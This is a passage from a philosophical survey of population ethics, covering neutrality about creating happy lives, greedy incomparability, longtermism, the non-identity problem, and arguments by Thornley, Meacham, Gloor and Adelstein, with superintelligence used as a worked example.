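In the second outcome, Csaba and Beom-seok both have modest lives that are worth living, so neutrality implies that adding nobody is not better. The third outcome seems better than the second, since Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses only two. If adding nobody were better than the third outcome, it would also be better than the second, which neutrality rules out. So adding a miserable Beom-seok and a happy Csaba doesn't have to make things worse.

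The reply allows happy lives to offset miserable ones on a large scale. Suppose we rank outcomes that contain the same people by their total welfare. If a future population's total welfare is positive, some population of the same size, with lives all barely worth living, has a smaller total. Adding that population would be neutral, and the actual population is better, so adding the actual one cannot be worse than adding nobody. By this test, it would be acceptable to create the three children with welfare levels of 10, 10 and −1, which the harm minimisation view forbids.

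Mogensen claims only that the asymmetry is *consistent* with preferring Csaba's gain to Beom-seok's loss. Some people will reject that preference because it means making Beom-seok's life miserable to improve a life already worth living. If they think no amount of happiness for others could justify this, the reply won't persuade them, and they may well have to agree with Holtug. But giving misery this priority goes well beyond the asymmetry. Mogensen also points out that the argument for extinction leaves out other animals. Human extinction wouldn't end their suffering, so even a person who cares only about preventing misery needs to know what would happen to them.

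### Benefits that added people cancel out

Mogensen's reply shows that a future with some miserable people in it need not be worse than extinction, but not that it would be better. Greediness makes that surprisingly hard to establish, because added people can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Take (5, –), (6, 1) and (5, 5):

1. (5, 5) is not better than (5, –), because it only adds a person with a good life.
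2. (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), since the total is higher and everyone is equally well off.
3. So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, –). If it were, (5, 5) would be better than (5, –) too.

The outcome (6, 1) is not an improvement on (5, –), even though Afryea is better off, Beom-seok has a life worth living, and nobody is worse off.

This is probably the harder direction to accept, because the only person who exists either way gains and no one loses. By contrast, when someone loses out and someone new comes into existence, it may seem reasonable to call the two outcomes difficult to compare.

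Greediness helps with one objection to neutrality. *Puzzles for everyone*, a reply to people who reject the total view because of the repugnant conclusion, argues that neutrality has two even more repugnant implications. If happy lives are neutral, the prospect of a utopia is no better than that of a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for the people now alive could more than make up for the extinction of everyone who would have come after them. Neutrality does seem to have the first implication, at least if only welfare counts. Whether it has the second depends on the version of neutrality. Suppose the party raises Afryea from 5 to 6 and prevents Beom-seok from ever existing. The alternative, (5, 5), is better than (6, 1), which is not worse than (6, –). So (6, –) is not better than (5, 5), and the party doesn't make up for his absence. This argument fails only if the party is worth at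 least as much to Afryea as Beom-seok's whole life would have been to him. No party would be worth as much as 10³⁸ flourishing lives, but because the outcomes are incomparable, holding the party would not be worse than creating those lives.

### What neutrality asks of people alive now

Many people find neutrality attractive because it seems to spare them from large obligations to bring about a future with enormous numbers of people. Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In a 2022 review of a longtermist book by MacAskill, the philosopher Kieran Setiya argued that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake", because extra lives don't in themselves make the world better.

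Katie Steele answers Setiya in a talk, *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022), and returned to the subject in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). She argues that neutrality doesn't free present people from large demands, because greedy neutrality lets added lives offset any loss to them. Her recipe is to add people whose lives are barely worth living, and then to look for a better outcome that contains the same number of people. If we rank such outcomes by total welfare, the recipe works like this:

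1. Start with eight billion people at level 50 and nobody else.
2. Add 10¹³ people at level 1. By neutrality, the result is not worse. (On Bostrom's cautious estimate, delay costs more than this many lives every second.)
3. Take away all 50 units from each of the original eight billion, a loss of 400 billion units, and raise each added person from 1 to 1.05, a gain of 500 billion. The same people exist and the total is higher, so this is better than step 2.
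4. The outcome is therefore not worse than the one in step 1, although the original people have lost everything that made their lives worth living.

On the total view, the final outcome is much better than the first, so anyone who could choose between them would have a strong reason to impose the sacrifice. On greedy neutrality, the two are incomparable, so the added lives offset the loss without outweighing it. A defender of neutrality would merely lack one objection to the sacrifice, which is that it makes the world worse. But as Steele stresses, predictions about future people still matter when we decide what to do to present people, which critics of longtermism had hoped to avoid.

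Steele finds it more disturbing that added lives can also offset any *gain* to present people. Setiya asked readers to compare world peace, the death of 99 per cent of humanity, and human extinction. He thinks many longtermists underestimate the gap between the first two relative to the gap between the last two. If adding happy people is neutral, the absence of future generations doesn't make extinction vastly worse than the death of 99 per cent. But neutrality plausibly also makes world peace incomparable with extinction, even though peace is far better for everyone alive and the people who come later would have excellent lives.

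A similar argument applies to superintelligence. Ignoring future generations on Earth, suppose superintelligence would give each of the eight billion people alive today 100 extra units of welfare and lead to 10³⁸ settlers at level 80. In a second outcome, present people gain nothing, and the same settlers share slightly more than those 800 billion units on top of their level 80. Each settler's share is far less than a trillionth of a unit, but total welfare is higher, so the second outcome is better than the first. Yet the second outcome only adds happy people to the world without superintelligence, so by neutrality it is not better than that world. Since the first outcome is worse than the second, it can't be better than that world either. So if the neutral range has no upper limit and we rank outcomes with the same people by total welfare, building superintelligence would not be an improvement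 even if everyone alive gained a great deal and everyone it brought into existence flourished.

The obvious response is necessitarianism, which counts only necessary people and so doesn't trade present people's welfare against that of people who might never exist. On this view, superintelligence is better in this example because it is better for the eight billion, and the sacrifice in Steele's recipe is plainly worse. Setiya seems to have something like this in mind, since he wants us to focus on improving the lives of those who will exist. But necessitarianism cannot explain why (5, 5) is better than (5, 1) when (5, –) is also possible.

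Steele notes that Broome seems to assume a version of neutrality on which even two populations of the same size are hard to compare if they contain different people. Comparing all populations of the same size by their totals would make neutrality less greedy, because fewer outcomes would be incomparable, but the examples show that much of the greediness would remain.

She thinks that people who want to resist longtermist demands should instead question the empirical assumptions, such as whether sacrifices today would really lead to so many good lives. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, reaches a similar conclusion from a set of impossibility results. He suspects that anyone who robustly rejects longtermism on purely moral grounds has to accept greater theoretical drawbacks than someone who accepts it.

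Broome also mentions that we could save part of the intuition by treating it as a claim about responsibilities. A couple might do nothing wrong by choosing not to have a child, even if having one would make the world better. He thinks we might similarly be entitled to ignore global warming's effects on population size, however good or bad those effects are. The arguments about greediness don't count against this version, because they concern which outcomes are better. But it is hard to explain why a civilisation may ignore so much value when it doesn't face the burdens that excuse a couple.

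### Letting the options decide which outcome is better

In 2022, Frick proposed a different way to avoid greediness, which Mogensen describes. Frick had already argued in his dissertation that an outcome is better when, under certain conditions, people have more reason to bring it about. Since reasons can depend on what else is possible, which of two outcomes is better can depend on the other options. He applies this to the first case of greediness as follows:

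- If the only options are (5, –) and (5, 1), the second is not worse.
- If the only options are (5, 1) and (4, 4), the second is better.
- If the only options are (5, –) and (4, 4), the *first* is better, because everyone who exists in it is better off than everyone who exists in the other.
- If all three are available, (5, 1) is worse than (5, –), because choosing it would be unjust to Beom-seok, who could have had 4.

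The argument for greediness relies on two claims, that (5, 1) is no worse than (5, –) and that (5, 1) is worse than (4, 4). On Frick's view, the first claim is false whenever (4, 4) is available, so the argument fails. A loss to Afryea plus a neutral addition is then bad overall, as the decomposition principle requires.

Mogensen objects that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them. Suppose the size of the next generation depends entirely on the weather. Nobody treats Beom-seok unjustly if (5, 1) happens, so nothing makes it worse than (5, –), and Broome's argument works as before. Frick would have to say that (4, 4) is worse than (5, –) when somebody can choose between them but not when the weather determines which happens. But his explanation of why it is worse, that everyone in it is worse off, applies equally in both situations.

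Frick could perhaps evaluate natural outcomes as if someone were choosing between the two being compared. But then (5, –) would be better than (4, 4), and (4, 4) better than (5, 1), while (5, –) would not be better than (5, 1). He would have to give up the assumption that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Most philosophers would find this harder to accept than greediness. His proposal seems more convincing as an account of what people ought to choose, where the available options naturally matter, than as an account of how good the world is.

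### Reasons to want a future that don't depend on added happiness

A person who thinks that adding happy people is neutral can still have other reasons to want humanity to continue. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what gives meaning to people's lives depends on their belief that others will live after them. Cancer research, social reform and keeping up a tradition would all lose much of their point if humanity were about to end. These reasons come from the concerns of people who already exist, so they don't conflict with the asymmetry.

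Frick thinks that reasons based on people's own projects fade after a few generations, since hardly anyone's projects depend on what happens ten thousand years from now. Such reasons therefore can't fully explain why it seems worthwhile to watch for asteroids that might not arrive for millennia. He also cites Jonathan Glover's thought experiment about a drug that would make everyone alive infertile but so happy that they wouldn't mind being the last generation. Glover thinks it would be wrong to take the drug, even though nobody alive would lose out.

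Frick's explanation is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He points to humans' capacities for language, moral thought, art and science, and to their sense of history. Many people already value endangered species and languages this way, and try to preserve them without believing that their survival would be better for anyone. Valuing such a thing properly partly means wanting it to last. Each generation therefore has a moral reason to help humanity survive, although this reason could give way if future lives would be too bleak to be worth living.

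James Lenman had challenged this kind of view. Few people think it matters whether more white rhinos are alive at any one time, as long as the species exists, so he asked why it should matter whether there are more *generations* of white rhinos, or of human beings. Frick answers that Lenman treats final value as something to maximize, whereas cherishing something gives us a reason to keep it going once it exists. We can cherish Aboriginal culture in Australia, and want it to survive, without thinking that the world would be better if the culture had more members. Nor do we have to regret that there was no jazz in the sixteenth century.

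If Frick is right, the final value of humanity supports survival but not vast expansion. He says there is no moral reason to promote humanity's growth to ever greater numbers. Gregory Kavka, by contrast, imagines God choosing between one inhabited planet and two, with everyone equally happy, and strongly feels that two would be better. Kavka's judgement supports filling the galaxy, but anyone who thinks adding happy people is neutral must reject it.

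Cherishing humanity could still justify modest space settlement. Earth won't stay habitable forever, and people spread over several worlds would be harder to wipe out. A handful of well-separated colonies might be enough for both purposes. Nothing in Frick's argument implies that 10³⁸ people alive at once would be better than ten billion.

What counts as humanity also matters. Frick imagines human beings who lay eggs and die before their young hatch, so that no generation knows the one before. The species would survive but lose much of what makes it valuable, such as relationships between parents and children. Mogensen suggests that people who want to conserve humanity will naturally define it by mental and physical similarity to people today, and so will not count radically alien descendants. Simulated minds that shared our psychology might qualify, but if superintelligence led to minds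 very unlike ours, humanity would not survive through them. A person who cherishes humanity as it is might then have a reason to oppose the most ambitious versions of a settled galaxy.

Mogensen doubts that we can appeal to final value to show even that survival is better than extinction. If adding happy people can cancel a benefit to Afryea, it can presumably also cancel the value of humanity's survival, which requires adding people. This objection is strong against the claim that survival makes the world better. It is weaker against Frick's claim that we have a moral reason to preserve what we cherish, because a person can have such a reason even when neither outcome is better.

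He also questions whether humanity deserves to be cherished. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of conserving valuable things, held that it applies only to things that are valuable on the whole, and not to an unjust society with some good features. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy. People who want to conserve other species can also object that human activity has driven vertebrate extinction rates at least as high as those in the five great mass extinctions. These points raise doubts about whether humanity deserves to be cherished, but they do not settle the question. A painting can be worth preserving whatever its owner did, and most of the people who would be part of humanity's continued existence have done nothing comparable to these crimes.

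Achievement is another possible source of value. In a note to his 2017 article, Frick allows that the existence of Van Gogh or Kafka may have made the world better because of their art, whether or not their lives went well for them. Parfit thought the highest human achievements might still lie ahead, and that this was a reason to care about humanity's survival. But it is doubtful that achievement adds up as welfare does on the total view. Mogensen finds it more plausible to average it, and remarks that Francis Ford Coppola's film career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980. Thomas Hurka has suggested that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is the most valuable, and that repetitions are worth less and less until they are worth nothing. In that case, a larger civilisation would be better in this respect only while it kept finding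 new things worth doing, and most of 10³⁸ people might well add no value of this kind.

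## Different future people and choices made in steps

Neutrality is a claim about adding people, but many decisions also determine *which* people will exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She is too young to care for it well, so it has a hard life, though one worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, she could have given a child a much better life. Most people think she should have waited. But her decision hasn't made her child worse off, because a child conceived seven years later would have been a different person, and the child she has at 14 would never have existed. This undermines the obvious explanation of why she should have waited, which is that having a child so early is bad for the child. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices the non-identity problem.

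The usual argument for neutrality implies that creating a person whose life is barely worth living is no worse than creating a different person whose life is wonderful. It assumes that an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, and that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Larry Temkin raises a related objection to the first assumption, known as the person-affecting restriction. Many people would think it better to create three people at level 50 than three others at levels 40, 50 and 60, because the first group is equal, although this is not better for any particular person.

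In Pummer's society-wide example, humanity can carry on as usual or cut its carbon emissions. The cuts would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now, but the trillions who live two centuries from now and later would have much better lives. The cuts would also change when people conceive, so eventually the two possible futures would have nobody in common. If everyone's life would be worth living either way, carrying on as usual is worse for no one except the people who never exist, and they have no complaint. It still seems clear that humanity should cut emissions.

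A decision about superintelligence would change who is born in the same way. So if humanity decided to forgo it, hardly anyone living in the 2300s would be worse off as a result, even if life then would have been far better with superintelligence.

### Narrow and wide views

Suppose you can create either Amy at wellbeing level 1 or a different person, Bobby, at level 100, and nobody else is affected. A narrow person-affecting view permits either choice, while a wide view requires you to create Bobby. If creating nobody were also an option, both views would permit it. Boonin, Horton and Podgorski, among others, accept the narrow verdict. Hare and Frick have developed wide views, as did Parfit late in his life.

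The difference between narrow and wide views matters even to someone who thinks extra lives add no value. Suppose ten billion people would live in the 2300s at wellbeing level 50 without superintelligence, and a different ten billion at level 80 with it. The gap of 30 units per person is a reason to build superintelligence on a wide view but not on a narrow one. If one future also had far more people, the answer on a wide view would depend on its formula for comparing populations of different sizes.

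Tomi Francis has an argument against the narrow verdict as a claim about value. Adam already exists, and you will create either Eve or Steve:

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Steve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eve comes out ahead | 99 | 100 | – |
| Adam comes out ahead | 100 | 99 | – |
| Steve exists instead | 99 | – | 1 |

The two outcomes with Eve seem equally good, because they only swap her level with Adam's. The one with Adam at 100 and Eve at 99 is better than the outcome with Steve, since Adam gains and Eve is far happier than Steve. So the one with Adam at 99 and Eve at 100 is also better than the outcome with Steve. Adam is at 99 in both of these, and they differ only in whether Eve exists at 100 or Steve at 1, so creating the happier person is better.

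A necessitarian can resist the argument by counting only Adam's welfare, but must then ignore Eve's welfare even when comparing the two outcomes in which she exists. Another response is to accept that creating Eve is better but insist that creating Steve is permissible. Because of this second response, Thornley states his own objections in terms of what people may do. The narrow and wide views below are also about what people may do.

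Pummer defends a position between the two. He distinguishes reasons that can make an act required from reasons that can only make it permissible. Suffering in a possible life is a reason of the first kind against creating it, even if the life would be good overall, while happiness is only a reason of the second kind in favour. Suppose Amy and Bobby would each have sixty happy years, but Amy would also have six months of suffering. Her happiness would be enough to justify creating her despite her suffering if the alternative were nobody, but it can't justify choosing her over Bobby, who would be just as happy. So when all three options are available, you may create Bobby or nobody, but not Amy.

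Pummer accepts the narrow verdict that you may create either Amy, who would have forty happy years, or Bobby, who would have sixty, if neither would suffer at all. He suspects that people who disagree are imagining some boredom or frustration in Amy's life. This is plausible, since almost nobody has met someone who was never even mildly bored. But the verdict means that his view treats a future without suffering very differently from ordinary ones. Suppose superintelligence could lead either to good lives or to superb lives for different people, all free of suffering. On his basic account, the extra happiness would count in favour of the superb lives, but humanity could permissibly choose the good ones.

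### A third option for narrow views

Thornley, who also argues against person-affecting views from cases in which one person divides into two, has constructed a dilemma that is meant to defeat every such view. Against narrow views, he adds a third option to the choice between Amy and Bobby and calls the result Expanded Non-Identity:

- Create Amy at 1.
- Create Bobby at 100.
- Create both of them at 10.

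When only Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100 were available, a narrow view permitted either. With all three available, it has to accept at least one of these verdicts:

1. Creating Amy at 1 is still permissible. You may then choose an option even though another is better for everyone in it, adds only a person with a good life, and leaves everybody equally well off.
2. Creating both at 10 is permissible. You may then leave Bobby 90 units worse off than he could have been, just to create Amy with a mediocre life. The verdict would be the same if Bobby could have had a million units.
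3. Only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible. An option that it would be wrong to choose has then made it wrong to create Amy at 1, which was permissible before.

The complaint theories of Horton, Podgorski and McDermott divide neatly over this case:

| Theory | What it permits | Verdict it accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horton's | Amy at 1, or Bobby at 100 | 1 |
| Podgorski's | Both at 10, or Bobby at 100 | 2 |
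| Harm minimisation | Bobby at 100 | 3 |

On Horton's theory, Amy can't reasonably object to having 1, because Bobby could object to the only option that is better for her. On Podgorski's, creating both at 10 defeats creating Amy at 1, and creating Bobby at 100 defeats creating both. But creating Bobby doesn't defeat creating Amy at 1, so it doesn't cover creating both, which remains permissible. Thornley's cases against these two theories have the same structure. On the harm minimisation view, Amy has a complaint of 9 if you create her at 1, because she could have had 10. Bobby has a complaint of 90 if you create both, and nobody has a complaint if you create him at 100.

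The third verdict is probably the easiest to accept, though Thornley compares it to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, Morgenbesser orders apple. When the waiter returns to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. The joke is that the cherry pie gives him no reason to switch. A defender of the narrow view can reply that the third option, unlike the cherry pie, does supply a reason, because Amy could now have had 10, so giving her 1 leaves her worse off than she had to be.

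The reply explains where Amy's complaint comes from, but the only way to give her 10 is to take 90 units from Bobby, which the same view forbids. Thornley also points out that someone could make more of your options permissible just by removing an option you weren't allowed to choose. A defender can accept this without contradiction, and people already drawn to narrow views may not find it very surprising.

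### Two levers for wide views

Wide views handle Expanded Non-Identity easily. They forbid creating Amy at 1 even without the third option, so adding that option doesn't change anything. Thornley's objection to wide views concerns choices made one after another.

Imagine two levers. If you pull the left one, you create Amy at 1. Bobby will come into existence at 100 unless you pull the right one. In One-Shot Non-Identity, a rope ties the levers together, so you must pull both or neither. A wide view forbids pulling both, because you would be creating Amy instead of Bobby. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, there is no rope. You decide about the left lever first, and can't reverse that decision when you come to the right one. Thornley then argues as follows:

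1. With the rope, it is wrong to pull both levers.
2. The rope makes no moral difference, so it is also wrong to pull both levers one after the other.
3. It isn't wrong to pull the left lever, which only creates Amy with a good life.
4. So if you have created Amy, it must be wrong to pull the right lever.
5. Whether it is wrong to pull the right lever doesn't depend on what you did before, so it is wrong even if you never created Amy.
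6. If you don't pull the right lever, you create Bobby. You are therefore required to create a happy person, which person-affecting views deny.

A wide view has to reject step 2, 3 or 5. If it rejects step 2, it implies that you may do in two steps what you may not do in one, even though the rope makes no difference to Amy or Bobby.

Rejecting step 3 means that it is wrong to create Amy because you might later decline to create Bobby, even if Amy's level were 99 and even though creating her doesn't stop you from creating him. Thornley argues that this implies that, other things being equal, parents may not have children until they reach the age at which they can give a child the best possible life.

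If step 5 is false, you have to create Bobby, but only if you created Amy earlier. Thornley imagines a friend who asks you whether to have a child. You would have to ask about the friend's previous children, because if one of them has a worse life than the new child would have, your friend must have the new child. But if your friend once turned down the chance to have an even happier child, having this one is wrong, however wonderful its life would be.

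This could have a bizarre consequence if we treat humanity as a single agent. Suppose humanity forgoes superintelligence and so passes up the chance to create people at level 100. It would then be wrong for later generations to create people at level 50. If a wide view makes the past relevant in this way, forgoing superintelligence could give later generations a reason to stop having children.

Defenders do best to reject step 2 by arguing that what you may do depends on what you can still bring about. Before you touch either lever, any plan that ends with Amy alone is wrong, because you could still end up with Bobby alone. Once Amy exists, that is no longer possible. You can only choose whether to add Bobby, and you may decline, just as you may decline to add anyone else. If you made a mistake, it was creating Amy without first committing to create Bobby.

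The comparison is with a case of Parfit's, in which a driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in a desert. The driver reads faces very well, and will take the hitchhiker to town only if the hitchhiker really will pay on arrival. The hitchhiker does best by making a binding commitment to pay, even though paying will bring no further benefit once they reach town. Thornley replies that this commitment is good for the hitchhiker, whereas a commitment to create Bobby isn't good for Amy. If it is good for Bobby, then existing is good for him, and it becomes hard to deny that we should create him in other cases too. A defender can answer that, on a wide view, what matters is how well off people are, whoever they turn out to be, so the commitment needn't benefit anyone in particular.

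Thornley also asks about people who can't commit themselves. They are permitted to pull the levers separately but not together, so the rope still matters. Olle Risberg suggested to him that it matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies with a case in which four buttons create Amy alone, Bobby alone, both or neither. Risberg's explanation implies that you may create Amy alone, since you could also create both or neither. But a wide view should surely forbid this when you could create Bobby alone instead. The explanation in terms of what you can still bring about gives the right answer here, because you can still create Bobby alone. However, it still allows someone to reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps, which seems a worse problem for a policy that unfolds over decades than for a puzzle about levers.

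### Whether other options can matter

Narrow and wide views both come under pressure to accept that whether an act is permissible can depend on what else you could do. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, defends a similar claim about value, that whether one outcome is worse than another can depend on a third. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* illustrates the claim about permissibility. If you can create a person at level 5 or create nobody, either is permissible. If you could also create the same person at level 10, it becomes wrong to create them at 5. Most people who accept a person-affecting view will find that natural. This case is less controversial than the third verdict on Expanded Non-Identity because the option that makes the difference here is one you are allowed to choose.

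Meacham also argues that everyone who wants to keep certain common judgements has to accept this kind of dependence. He uses three populations from a puzzle of Parfit's, the mere-addition paradox:

| Population | Members | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 10 people at 10 | 100 |
| Mixed | 10 people at 10 and 10 more at 5 | 150 |
| Equal | 20 people at 9 | 180 |

In a choice between Small and Mixed, either seems permissible, since Mixed only adds people with good lives. Between Mixed and Equal, only Equal seems permissible. Between Small and Equal, many people would permit only Small. Suppose all three are available and these judgements still hold. Mixed is wrong because Equal is available, and Small is wrong too because it has the same status as Mixed. Equal is wrong because Small is available. No option is then permissible, which can't be right when you have to choose one.

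This is a good argument that the three judgements can't all be true unless the ranking depends on which options are available, but someone can reject one of the judgements instead. A defender of the total view, for example, prefers Equal to Small and so keeps a fixed ranking.

Pummer describes a case that causes trouble for anyone who only compares options in pairs:

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
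| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 50 | – |
| B | – | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | – | 100 |

Bobby's interests favour B over A, Carley's favour C over B, and Amy's favour A over C. Each option loses to another, so if losing once made an option wrong, all three would be wrong. Pummer lists several ways to avoid this result, such as permitting whichever option loses by the least, but doesn't choose between them. On the harm minimisation view, which compares all the options at once, there is a complaint of 50 against each, so all three are permitted.

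Dependence on other options can also have very implausible implications. Campbell and Kaczmarek showed that, in the case of Wilma, choice-dependent theories require a woman to make a great sacrifice to have a happy child, just because she could impermissibly have had a miserable one. A defender therefore has to explain why a particular option matters, and the explanation has to give believable results.

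### Meacham's matching of people across outcomes

Meacham offers a detailed theory of this kind. He keeps the harm minimisation procedure, which adds up how far people fall short of their best available option, but changes the way in which we identify people across outcomes. For each pair of outcomes, he matches the people in one with people in the other according to four rules:

1. Nobody has more than one match, and no two people share a match.
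2. A person who already exists at the time of the choice is matched with themselves.
3. As many people as possible have a match.
4. If several ways of matching satisfy these rules, use one that gives the outcome you are assessing the least harm.

Suppose Parfit's girl could have a child at level 5 now or a child at level 10 later. If we treat the children as unrelated people, neither falls short of anything, so both choices do zero harm and are permissible. Under Meacham's rules, we match the two children with each other, so the child she has now falls 5 units short and the girl ought to wait. This agrees with the explanation most people give at first, that having a child now is worse for her child.

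The same rules give all three judgements about Parfit's populations. When all three are available, choosing Small does no harm, choosing Mixed does 40 units of harm and choosing Equal does 10, so only Small is permissible. The theory also avoids the repugnant conclusion. If the choice is between ten people at 100 and an enormous number at 1, choosing the larger population does 990 units of harm, because ten of its members each fall 99 units short, while choosing the smaller one does none.

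In a case that leaves aside everyone alive today, ten billion future people would live at level 50 without superintelligence, while 10³⁸ different people would live at level 80 with it. The theory matches each of the ten billion with one of the 10³⁸, whose life would be 30 units better, so forgoing superintelligence does 300 billion units of harm and building it does none. The theory requires building superintelligence because future people's lives would be better, even though the unmatched people count for nothing.

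This result is fragile, however. If ten billion of the 10³⁸ settlers were at level 50 instead of 80, rule 4 would match the people in the smaller future with those settlers, and forgoing superintelligence would do no harm. This change affects fewer than one settler in 10²⁷, and those settlers would still have good lives, so it is hard to see why it should make such a large difference.

A case that Meacham credits to James Patten causes a different problem. You can create nobody, two people at 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9. In the first pair, the person at 5 could have had 6, and in the second, the person at 9 could have had 10. Creating either pair therefore does one unit of harm, and the theory requires you to create nobody. If only one of the pairs were available, you would be allowed to create it. Creating nobody would still be required if creating either pair also gave an existing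 person an extra half a unit, because creating nobody would then do only half a unit of harm.

Meacham thinks we find this odd because we wrongly assume that other options can't matter. He compares a choice between creating nobody, a pair with welfare levels of 5 and 10, and a pair with levels of 10 and 20. Everyone agrees that being able to create the happier pair makes it wrong to create the less happy one. But in that case one pair is better off throughout, whereas in Patten's case neither is, and the option of creating either pair makes it wrong to create the other. If humanity settled the galaxy, there would be countless ways to distribute welfare among the settlers, and small shortfalls could add up to an enormous harm. The theory might then forbid settlement only because there were several good ways to do it.

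The theory has other problems. Like the harm minimisation view, it doesn't let happy people offset miserable ones, so it forbids creating one person at 5 together with another at −5. It also relies on David Lewis's counterpart theory, which holds that claims about what could have happened to a person are really about similar people in other possible worlds. Someone who rejects counterpart theory can still use Meacham's procedure, but then it is less clear why a stranger's higher welfare in another outcome should give anyone a complaint. Meacham grants that one version of his theory may be only "person-affecting-ish".

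### Doing without a single ranking

Lukas Gloor proposes a more radical response in *Population ethics without axiology*. He doesn't think there is a correct axiology, or theory of what is good in itself, though most work on population ethics starts by looking for one. He takes ethics to be about people's interests and goals. These give fairly clear guidance when the same people will exist whatever we do. But when we decide whom to create, we also decide how many sets of interests there will be and what they contain, so we can't settle the choice by those interests alone.

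Gloor therefore allows several ways of being ambitious about doing good. One person might focus on people who exist or are sure to exist, another on creating as many happy lives as possible, and a third on preventing bad lives. All of them must respect a minimal morality, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk". Someone who focuses on existing people needn't do what is best for possible people, but mustn't disregard their interests in a way that every plausible view would condemn. He compares this person to a parent who gives most of their effort to humanity at large but still must not neglect their own children.

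If you can just as easily create Amy at wellbeing level 1 or Bobby at level 100, choosing Amy is careless. Gloor imagines the two of them deciding what to ask of you before they know which level each would get, if either exists. They might want you to create both, or nobody, or only the happier person, but they would never ask you to create only the person at level 1. The objection to creating the less happy person weakens as the alternative becomes more demanding. Parents should wait a few days to spare a child a serious illness, but someone who badly wants a child at age 20 needn't wait fifteen years for a technology that would make the child happier. If they have another chance to have a child fifteen years later, they face a new decision.

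This avoids most of the trouble with the levers, since the verdicts don't all have to come from one ranking. Thornley objects that it makes an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intentions, which are usually thought to affect only how much blame the agent deserves. Gloor can reply that people are required to make a small effort when it would help, and that intentions matter because they show whether someone tried.

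Gloor's framework requires giving up the idea that there is a single right answer about the future, so readers who believe in objective moral truths can't use it to find out which ambition is correct. It still allows the total view as a personal commitment. Forgoing superintelligence wouldn't breach the minimal morality just because happy settlers would never exist, since that is no loss on some of the views he considers defensible. But someone devoted to creating happy lives could reasonably regard forgoing it as a disaster, and Gloor would want the two sides to cooperate.

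### Adelstein's sequence of buttons

Thornley's levers show that acceptable steps can lead to a result that a wide view forbids. Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, uses a sequence of steps to argue directly that there is a reason to create happy people. His example has two buttons:

| | Stranger aged 70 | New person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press neither button | No extra time | – |
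| Press only the first | One extra year | Lives to 70 |
| Press both | No extra time | Lives to 90 |

The argument needs three premises:

1. *Generative Improvement.* You should press a button that benefits an existing person and creates someone with a good life, even if it will give you the chance to press the button described next.
2. *Modification Improvement.* Once you have pressed it, you should press a second button that cancels the benefit and gives the new person, who is now certain to exist, a benefit many times larger.
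3. *Sequential Desirability.* If you should press a series of buttons, you should also press a single button that has the same effects.

It follows that you should press a single button whose only effect is to create a happy person who will live to 90. By "should", Adelstein means that you have most reason to press it, and he doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong.

Adelstein then extends the argument to cases where creating someone makes their creator suffer. Suppose one button creates a child with 50 units of well-being and 49.9 of suffering, so that its life is barely good. A second button removes 40 units of the child's suffering but makes you suffer 39. He thinks you have most reason to accept some suffering if this spares your own child more. So you have reason to press both, and therefore to press a single button that creates a child with a net 40.1 units of well-being and makes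 you suffer 39. He concludes that creating a person is worthwhile whenever the good in their life exceeds the harm to their creator. He acknowledges that repeating such steps seems to lead to the repugnant conclusion, which he thinks we could accept. We could also weaken the premises so that they support creating only very happy people.

Modification Improvement is difficult to reject because, after you press the first button, the new person will exist whatever you do, so even a necessitarian has to count that person's extra twenty years. A defender who thinks the rope matters in Thornley's case may already doubt Sequential Desirability, since it also treats several steps and a single step alike. But rejecting it doesn't help much, because the other two premises would still favour a series of acts whose only effect is to create a happy person, which is nearly as awkward for the asymmetry.

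That leaves Generative Improvement, which someone who accepts greedy neutrality can reject. They can say that creating the new person is incomparable with not creating them, and that an extra year for the stranger isn't enough to change this. Adelstein answers that *some* benefit to an existing person must be enough. If pressing the button gave the stranger more welfare every second than anyone in history has enjoyed, surely you should press it. The second button can then offer the new person an even larger benefit.

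A defender can technically avoid this argument if welfare has a maximum. Suppose that nobody can have more than 100,000 units, that creating a person is worthwhile only if existing people gain at least 50,000, and that cancelling their gain requires a benefit four times as large. The second button would then have to provide 200,000 units, which is impossible. But the defender would need a reason to choose such numbers. In Adelstein's more concrete version, the first button gives an existing person seventy more happy years, the second gives the new person three hundred instead, and both still look worth pressing.

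Foresight is a better reason to reject the premise. If you know you will press the second button, you know the stranger will never get the extra year. Pressing the first button is then no better than doing nothing for the people who exist anyway, so you don't have to press it. The economist Partha Dasgupta's procedure gives the same answer when all the options are available at once. You first discard any option that is worse than another containing the same people, and then choose whatever is best for the people who exist anyway. The first step rules out pressing only the first button, because pressing both is better for the same two people. The remaining options are equally good for the stranger, so either is permissible.

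Adelstein thinks the result is irrational behaviour. He imagines someone who is about to create a child in a way that also benefits a stranger. A friend offers to give the child twenty million times the stranger's benefit if the stranger goes without it. The would-be parent agrees that the offer is good and, because of that, decides not to have the child. A person who reasons like this might also choose a button that gives an existing person 8 units over one that gives 10, because the button that gives 10 leads to a further choice. Before pressing any button, they would have to hope that they later fail to do what they should.

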